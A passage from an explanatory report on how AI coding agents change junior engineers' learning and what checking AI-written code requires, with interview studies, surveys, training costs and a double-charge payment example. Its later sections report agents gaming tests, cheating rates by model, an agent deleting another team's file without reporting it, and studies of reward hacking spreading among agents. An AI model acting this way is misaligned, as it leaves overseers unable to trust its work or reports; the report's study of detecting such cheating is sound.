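| Writing | Types the code and looks up what she has forgotten | Describes the change and corrects the result |
| Debugging | Reproduces the fault, guesses the cause and tests the guess | Passes on the error and checks that it has gone |
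| Reading others' code | Reads widely to find where the change belongs | Reads a summary and the changed lines |
| Design | Works out one plan, often with a senior's help | Judges several plans a day |
| Explaining decisions | Explains her own choices | Explains choices the agent made |

A junior engineer working with AI gets less practice at finding things out and more at describing and judging. Her design practice may improve, since she comes across many more plans. But she learns to tell good plans from bad ones only if she sees how they turn out, which can take months.

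### Three interview studies

For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed five interns and eight junior developers in Brazil who had been in their roles for four months to two years. They coded the transcripts without a theory in mind and grouped the codes into themes.

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, researchers in South Korea held 14 interviews of about 50 minutes each in March 2026. Six were with senior engineers. The eight "juniors" were students or recent graduates who had not yet started work, so they could describe university courses and internships but not a junior engineer's job.

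*From Junior to Senior* combined interviews with a practical task. Five senior engineers described and rated problems that call for experience, and the researchers built the chosen one into a web application that froze without showing an error. The application had three faults, one of which made a page redraw itself endlessly. Ten American engineers with a year's experience or less had 30 minutes to repair it with Cursor, a coding agent, and ten minutes to write up what they had found. Five other senior engineers then reviewed the juniors' code and prompts.

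All three teams recruited largely through personal contacts, so their findings show what can happen but not how often.

### What juniors hand over

Most of the Brazilians said they used AI when they could check the result, regardless of deadline or difficulty. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". They used it for web page layouts, simple database operations, tests, debugging and reading existing code. They handled architecture, infrastructure and business rules, such as who qualifies for a refund, themselves.

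Bastos and Ribeiro conclude that newcomers with the least knowledge use AI more cautiously, but some of what their participants said conflicts with this. Participants said that AI let them finish tasks in languages they had not mastered and use libraries they had never tried. One let an AI write a business rule he didn't understand for a financial project. The client noticed the mistake, and the team had to undo the change. Juniors may check AI's work less on a busy day than they think they should.

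The American juniors used the AI differently depending on how well they knew the code. In familiar code, they asked for small edits and often knew roughly what the answer should look like. One stopped Cursor when it began making unrelated changes, because "the fix was a three-line change". In unfamiliar code, some accepted changes they didn't fully understand, while others refused to read long lists of edits and rejected them all. Several said they would have used the AI less with more time. Two who preferred asking it questions let it make the changes because time was short.

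These accounts fit the table, except that the Brazilians said they kept much of the design work. They handed reading and debugging to AI, the tasks that used to teach a newcomer how a system fits together.

### What they gain and lose

Juniors in both countries valued speed and quick answers. A Brazilian intern compared the AI to a tutor who doesn't give everyone the same answer. Two of the Americans said it helped them search an unfamiliar program quickly. Some let the agent write a draft, then checked it elsewhere and took notes. They may have used the time saved on writing to study.

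AI had a mixed effect on juniors' contact with seniors. In 12 of the 13 Brazilian interviews, juniors no longer asked seniors how to write something or which library to use. They asked instead about business rules, architecture and the team's conventions, and one said his questions were now much better prepared. Seniors probably prefer these conversations. But Bastos and Ribeiro point out that mentors used to learn from basic questions what a newcomer had not understood, so they may now have to look for those gaps themselves.

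Several juniors missed having to struggle. One Brazilian thought what he learned from AI was "much more forgettable" than what he learned by making a mistake and searching for the cause. A Korean student said she had seen only good examples and didn't know what to avoid. A senior in the same study thought that knowing how work should not be done was what made someone senior.

Some were also unsure of work they had handed in. A Brazilian intern used AI to add Google Maps to a program, had a colleague check the result and still felt uneasy. One of the Koreans had presented AI-generated material during an internship without understanding or checking it, because there wasn't time.

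In the American study, the juniors' average confidence that they could code without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5 over the debugging task, with six of the ten lowering their rating. The study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear whether using the agent caused the drop. Half an hour with a difficult fault could also have lowered their confidence. Seven rated their confidence in judging AI-written code at 4 out of 5 after the task, compared with two before. Most also said they had understood little of the program.

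### Pressure to use AI

Employers' expectations influence how much AI many developers use. In autumn 2026 Adaptavist, a technology company, published a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 52% said they used AI more than necessary in order to meet their employer's expectations, and 47% said their employer judged them on how much they used it rather than on the quality of their work. About 85% thought having time to solve problems properly was critical.

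The survey gives little sign that juniors feel worse than others. AI expectations had increased career anxiety for 52% of early-career developers, 54% of mid-career ones and 57% of experienced ones. Chance could easily explain the five-point gap between the first and last groups if the three groups were about the same size. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’*, reports that three in ten respondents said AI was already harming their career progression, and that the problems they cited included a lack of hands-on learning.

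A larger survey supports what the Brazilians said about checking. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 48% of the 14,304 people who answered a question on trust said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that developers mainly used AI to write code in familiar areas (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% used it to release software or run and repair live systems, so juniors who help when a live service breaks may still get some of the older kind of practice. These figures cover developers of all levels, though, and juniors may differ.

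### What juniors cannot know about their own learning

Juniors can report that they ask seniors fewer questions, but they can't observe what they would have learned without AI. For example, a young engineer who says he will never be as good as people who learned before AI can't compare himself with the engineer he would have become without it.

People also judge themselves more kindly than they judge others. Nearly all the Brazilians said that AI makes developers dependent, but nearly all denied that it had made them dependent. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* cites a study of novice programmers in which those who struggled while using AI often overestimated how well they had done. Juniors may also blame AI for ordinary beginners' worries, since people felt like impostors in their first year of a job long before ChatGPT.

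One student in a study by Korean researchers got the same grade in two related courses but felt he had learned more in the one where he relied less on ChatGPT. The study describes this as close to a controlled test, but that overstates the evidence because he was comparing different courses from memory. Testing him in both subjects without assistance would have been more informative.

The seniors' view is limited too. A Korean start-up founder who had dismissed many of his juniors saw "no impact whatsoever" and asked what a junior could do better than "a 100,000-won Claude subscription". He may be right about that year's output, but any shortage of experienced engineers would come later, and he himself said that nobody knew who would become the next senior. Another senior, at a large company, said that juniors' work and learning had hardly changed. The researchers suggest that formal training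 may protect juniors there, but they have only one account.

### How employers can train juniors

Most ways of training juniors take up seniors' time. If a senior costs $200,000 a year and works 40 hours a week, each weekly hour of teaching costs $5,000 a year.

Pairing a junior with a senior lets the junior pick up tacit knowledge that the senior might never think to write down, such as which file she opens first and which explanation she rules out. An hour of pairing a day costs $25,000 a year, close to the $30,000 cost of teaching in the earlier hiring example. The closest measured evidence comes from research that Ide cites, which found a benefit from sitting near experienced colleagues. But sitting near someone is not the same as pairing, and the result doesn't show whether pairing works when an agent writes the code.

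Requiring juniors to explain the code they submit for review should show whether they understand it. *From Junior to Senior* proposes that juniors also document and justify their main prompts. The seniors who tried reviewing such records had 12 minutes for each junior. At 12 minutes a change, reviewing five changes a week would take an hour and cost $5,000 a year. If an agent helped the junior submit 20 changes a week, the reviews would cost $20,000 a year, so a firm might review only some of them this way. The study did not compare juniors who had such reviews with juniors who didn't, so it doesn't measure their effect on learning.

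A junior could also ask the AI for an explanation and repeat it. A reviewer can make this harder by asking the junior what removing a particular line would do, then removing it to check the answer.

*Periods without AI* let juniors practise work that an agent would otherwise do. InfoQ's *How to Develop Software Engineering Skills in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that developing skill requires slowing down. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* points to nuclear power, where American rules require licensed operators to train regularly for emergencies on simulators. The main drawback is lost output. If a junior produces half as much without AI, one day a week without it reduces the week's output by 10%. Seniors would also have more questions to answer. Bastos and Ribeiro recommend exercises without AI but leave designing them to future research, so they report no results. A firm that rewards people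 for using AI would have to exempt these days, or juniors would lose rewards by taking part.

One Korean team gives newcomers real work in gradually larger steps. A newcomer first finds a small error in a live product, such as a missing full stop, and takes the fix through review and release. The fix itself matters little, but the newcomer learns how a change reaches customers. Later tasks are larger, and the team doesn't explain how to solve them. Finally, the team asks the newcomer to find a problem and solve it. This restores the progression from easy to hard work that surgical residents lost when surgical robots arrived. The senior who described the scheme gave no figures for how much senior time it took or how its newcomers did later.

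Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, both of Microsoft, propose giving some senior engineers formal teaching duties. Teaching would then be part of a senior's job, so it wouldn't depend on goodwill or spare time. A senior who spent six hours a week with each of four juniors would spend 60% of her time teaching, which would cost the firm $120,000 a year. Firms would also have to promote her for what her juniors learn, which is harder to measure than the software she delivers. Russinovich and Hanselman don't report a trial, so their proposal doesn't show whether the juniors would learn enough to justify the expense.

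If a firm can afford only one of these, explaining code in review is probably the best place to start. It costs little, takes place during work the firm already does, and lets the senior see which juniors need more help.

### Are juniors learning a different trade?

Some people think that juniors are giving up an old trade for a more valuable one. In *Software developers are becoming agent builders*, Doerrfeld (2026) reports that Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation thinks engineers must learn to build agents. *Coding With AI* describes developers shifting towards writing specifications and reviewing and editing AI suggestions. It draws on 57 YouTube videos by practitioners, so it records what people who chose to speak publicly believed by late 2025. One Brazilian junior expected the work to be "more and more" about the business and less about code, and Korean industry experts surveyed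 in 2025 expected the same.

The Lowell weavers learned a demanding job that hardly resembled handloom weaving, and people who judged them by the older craft would have overlooked their skill. Similarly, a junior who can divide a job among five agents, direct them and notice when one has misinterpreted its instructions has a skill that few engineers had in 2022. By 2026 agents could often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so one person who directs them well can produce a great deal.

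*The Ladder is Missing Rungs* (Allan, 2026) describes a "supervision paradox" that counts against this view, in which relying on AI disrupts the development of the juniors who will later have to oversee it. The Korean start-up founder similarly said that his generation could judge AI's output because of experience that the next generation would not have. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% of IT professionals in a European survey thought learning to code was worthwhile. But like machinists who recommend manual training, most of them presumably learned the manual way themselves. DevITJobs, which published the survey, also makes its money from technical recruitment.

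An unassisted coding test can't show whether juniors can learn to direct agents without much practice writing code by hand, because it measures only how well they code by hand. A fairer test would give everyone the same agents and a whole job, including unclear requirements and a difficult fault the agents can't repair on their own. It would compare two groups of juniors who started with the same ability and had worked for the same two years. One group would have spent nearly all its time directing agents, and the other would have spent a substantial part of it writing and debugging code by hand. If the first group did better, including on the difficult fault, that would be strong evidence that directing agents is a trade people can learn directly. If the second group did better, writing code by hand would still be part of learning that trade.

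Such a test should also include capable people who have never directed agents. If they caught up within a few weeks, the new skill would be real but quick to learn, and two years of practice would give juniors little advantage. Repeating the test with a newer agent would show how much of the skill lasts. Juniors who have learned to state clearly what a customer needs will still be able to use that skill with the next model, but those who have learned one model's habits may have to start again.

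## What checking AI-written code requires of people

An engineer who directs coding agents must still decide whether to accept their work. *Verification* means establishing that code does what people want, by reading, testing, debugging or proof. In practice, someone has to say what the code should do, read it, choose tests, find the cause of any failure and judge whether the design will last. Engineers often assume that only people who have written a lot of code can do these tasks. If some of these tasks don't require that experience, juniors can learn them even when agents write all the code.

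### A payment charged twice

Suppose customers of the online shop complain that their orders fail when the payment company is slow to reply. A junior engineer asks an agent to make the checkout more reliable, and it writes this function:

```
def pay(order):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return payments.charge(order.card, order.total)
        except Timeout:
            continue
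    raise PaymentFailed
```

The shop's code sends a charge to the payment company and waits ten seconds. If no reply arrives, the code sends the charge again. After three timeouts, it reports to the customer that the payment failed.

The agent also writes two tests, using a stand-in for the payment company so that nobody gets charged. In one test the stand-in replies at once, and in the other it times out twice and replies on the third try. The order goes through in both, so the tests pass.

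Now suppose the real payment company takes a customer's $60 after four seconds, but its reply takes twelve seconds to reach the shop. By then the shop has stopped waiting and sent the charge again. The payment company can't distinguish this from a second purchase, so it takes another $60. A timeout means only that the shop has received no reply, and the company may already have taken the money. The stand-in never takes money without replying, so the agent made the same mistake in the tests as in the code. If the shop has 5,000 orders a day and one payment in a thousand goes through with a late reply, about five customers a day will pay twice.

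The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique reference that the shop sends with every attempt at the same payment. If the payment company has already handled that reference, it returns the earlier result and doesn't charge the customer again. But if the code creates the key inside the loop, each attempt gets a new one and the fault remains. If the code creates the key once each time `pay` runs, a customer who sees an error and presses "pay" again can still be charged twice. Using the order number as the key prevents that, but if the customer's first card is declined and they try another, the payment company may return the same refusal.

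To find the original fault, someone has to know that a reply can get lost after the money has moved, and notice that the stand-in never loses a reply this way. A payments manager who has dealt with double charges might ask what happens when a reply is lost without being able to read the function, but seeing that the key is on the wrong line requires someone who can read code.

### Which parts need experience of writing code

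The shop's accountant could say that each order should be charged once. Thinking of the cases nobody mentioned, such as the declined card, is harder, and working with software probably helps because it shows how systems fail. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* may be right that thinking of these cases also takes a deep understanding of code, but testing that would mean comparing specifications written by people with and without coding experience.

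People need to know a programming language to read code written in it. They may also need to write a lot of code to learn to read it critically, but the evidence from machining is mixed. Mark, a machinist Hungwe describes, couldn't check a feed rate until he learned to calculate it himself. The engineers Martin and Beach describe, however, could write programs fluently and still overlook practical details that a checker should notice.

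Choosing tests depends mostly on knowing what can go wrong. A good test of the checkout would have the stand-in for the payment service take the money but lose the reply, and would then count the charges. An agent can write that test in seconds once someone asks for it. Engineers might learn which tests to ask for by writing code, but that is an assumption, and they might learn just as well by helping to repair live systems or reading accounts of other companies' failures.

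There is stronger evidence that practical experience helps people find the cause of a failure. The gap in the Trio trial was widest on debugging questions, and the experienced machinists in Martin and Beach's study could think of more causes for a less common fault than beginners could. In the shop's records, the two charges for one order might be almost exactly ten seconds apart. An engineer who remembers that the checkout waits ten seconds before retrying would suspect the retry at once, while someone else might spend a day investigating the payment company.

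Neither study separates the effects of writing code from those of debugging it, though. Participants without AI in the Trio trial wrote and debugged their own code, so either activity could have taught them. A better experiment would have some juniors write and debug code by hand while others only debugged code written by agents, then give everyone the same unfamiliar bug to fix. If the group that only debugged did as well, juniors could leave the writing to agents as long as they kept doing the debugging themselves.

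Judging a design probably takes the longest to learn, because a design's weaknesses may not appear for years. If the shop adds a second payment company, its engineers will find out whether they can reuse the retry code or have to rewrite it. People can learn to judge designs only by staying with a system or hearing from others who did, which doesn't necessarily involve writing the code. But today's senior engineers have written code, maintained it, dealt with customers and lived through failures during the same years, so no one can tell from their careers which of these experiences taught them to judge designs.

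### How much checking people still do

Many coding benchmarks count a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests, but the faulty checkout passed its tests too. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is stricter and measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. More than 20 experienced open-source developers prepared tasks from their own projects, each spending over 40 hours per task. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and the rest receive a weighted score. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the original version's grading had an 81% lower rate of false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

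In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, followed by Grok 4.7 with 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon with 26.3%. These scores can understate the share of changes that maintainers would accept. If every task counts equally, the overall score is the share of solutions that meet all the blocking criteria multiplied by the average score of those solutions. Since that average can't exceed 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions met the blocking criteria. If the average was 80%, about 57% met them, and a maintainer would have had to send back the other 43%.

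The tasks are harder than much everyday work, and OpenAI released a newer model in November, so agents probably do better than this on a typical small repair. The kinds of failure are more informative than the scores. An agent may fix a bug where the request mentions it and leave the same bug in nearby code. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, finds that models follow long, careful specifications very well but struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of a change. People are therefore needed most to write specifications and design software.

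Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that people remain involved while AI automates some parts of AI research. The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that by Google's account about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. But steering may just mean telling an agent what to build, so the 88% doesn't show how often a person read the code or found something wrong with it.

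*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude had written or co-written 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026. It also says that agents can merge changes with human review at each step or almost autonomously. Claude's share of research leadership is much lower, at 26% of the company's AI R&D work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI's results also vary by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Each company uses its own definitions, so these figures can't be ranked.

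Someone also has to check that an agent hasn't cheated, for example by altering the tests so that bad code passes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports more cheating rates from the same test.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
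|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 had the third-highest score in Cognition's October comparison but cheated in about half of the runs, so coding skill is a poor guide to whether an agent does the job honestly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. It would have passed a test that measured only free space.

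The scenarios are not a random sample of a firm's work, so the firm can't use the rates to predict how often its agents will cheat. Even if it could, a very low rate would make it hard for reviewers to stay attentive. At 0.8%, a reviewer would see one case of cheating in 125 runs, and Bainbridge's evidence on monitoring suggests that people would stop paying attention long before they had checked that many.

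### AI reviewers, generated tests and proofs

AI can take over much of this checking too, and it doesn't have to be very good to match human reviewers. When Cognition prepared its benchmark, people and AI systems re-examined solutions that the projects had already accepted, and often found cases the code didn't handle properly. In 80% of tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the one the project accepted. One auditing agent found a security vulnerability in accepted code, which Cognition confirmed and reported.

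Agents can also write better code than the experts who would check it. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Berkeley benchmark that removes the main contribution from the code of 48 published computer science papers and gives an agent five hours, without internet access, to write a better replacement. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of them. Where people can measure the result directly, as with a program's speed, they may not need to read the code, much as a manager can check a letter without knowing how to type.

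Automated tests could have caught the double charge even if nobody on the team had thought of it. Each payment attempt can end in one of three ways: the company takes the money and replies in time, takes the money but replies late, or takes nothing and the attempt times out. Since the loop stops at the first reply and makes at most three attempts, there are only 15 possible sequences. In eight, the customer pays at least twice. In three more, the customer pays once but the shop reports that the payment failed. The code behaves correctly in the remaining four, and the agent's two tests covered two of those. A program could try all 15 in under a second, as long as a person or a tool had included the case where the company takes the money but replies late.

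An AI reviewer can examine every change without getting tired. Suppose it misses 10 of every 100 faults and a human reviewer misses 40. If their misses are unrelated, only about four faults get past both (100 × 0.1 × 0.4). But suppose the AI's ten misses all depend on facts it didn't have, such as the terms of a shop's contract with its payment company. A person who knows those facts could catch all ten. A junior who knows nothing the AI lacks might catch none, and would add little to the review however carefully they read.

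Using AI to check AI is also less reliable if both make the same mistake, as with the consistent misreadings Richter and Papadakis found. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting cheating, and plants shortcuts in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them. This measures how often agents cheat, but it can't reveal a shortcut in a firm's own code that nobody planted.

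*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows what can happen when a team relies on tests alone. Across 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. AI review can still be useful, since the reviewer could reject the copies as well, but a firm whose agents share a record of past work should probably remove rejected cheats from it rather than just label them.

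Machine-checked proof, as in Djinnlang, is the strongest form of automated checking, but a proof is only as useful as the specification. Suppose an engineer requires that the shop charge at most once for each request, where *c*(*r*) is the number of charges caused by request *r*:

for every request *r*, *c*(*r*) ≤ 1

The faulty checkout satisfies this rule, because each retry is a new request. A proof could be entirely correct and customers would still pay twice. The shop actually needs a rule about orders, where *R*(*o*) is the set of all requests made for order *o*:

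for every order *o*, the sum of *c*(*r*) over all *r* in *R*(*o*) ≤ 1

A program that never charged anybody would satisfy this second rule, so the engineer also has to specify when the shop must take payment. The payment company's system is outside the shop's control, so the proof has to rely on an assumption about it. If the engineer assumes the company keeps idempotency keys forever but it deletes them after 24 hours, a later retry could charge the customer again.

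AI can also help with specifications. It could point out in plain English that the first rule lets a customer pay twice for one order, and the accountant could say, without reading any code, whether the shop wants to allow that. If agents become good at finding such questions, judging a specification may require much more knowledge of the business than of programming. Someone still has to know the answers, and some, such as what to do when a customer's first card is declined, are decisions the shop has to make.

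### Months of progress and years of training

AI improves much faster than a person can become a senior engineer. Gray Swan's four newest model reports are dated within one week, from 12 to 18 November 2026. A junior who starts in December 2026 would reach senior work between 2031 and 2036, by the estimate in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*.

A score from October 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how much checking people will do when today's beginners are senior. Better models may infer more of what users want, and companies may give the models access to the contracts and records they now lack. Nobody knows whether that will remove the need for senior engineers by 2033 or only change what they check.

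Firms have to decide whether to train juniors before they know whether they will need them as senior engineers. In the earlier hiring example, a firm with a coding agent expected to lose $52,300 on a junior. Suppose that lacking one senior engineer in seven years' time would cost an employer $300,000. For employers as a whole, training her would be worthwhile if the chance of needing her were above about 17% (52,300/300,000), even if no other employer gained anything from her before then. But with a 20% chance of leaving each year, she has only a 21% chance of still being at the firm that trained her. That firm would need to be about 83% sure that it would need her (52,300/(300,000 × 0.21)). If the chance were between 17% and 83%, the firm would save money by not training her, but the trade would be left short of an engineer whom it was in employers' shared interest to train.
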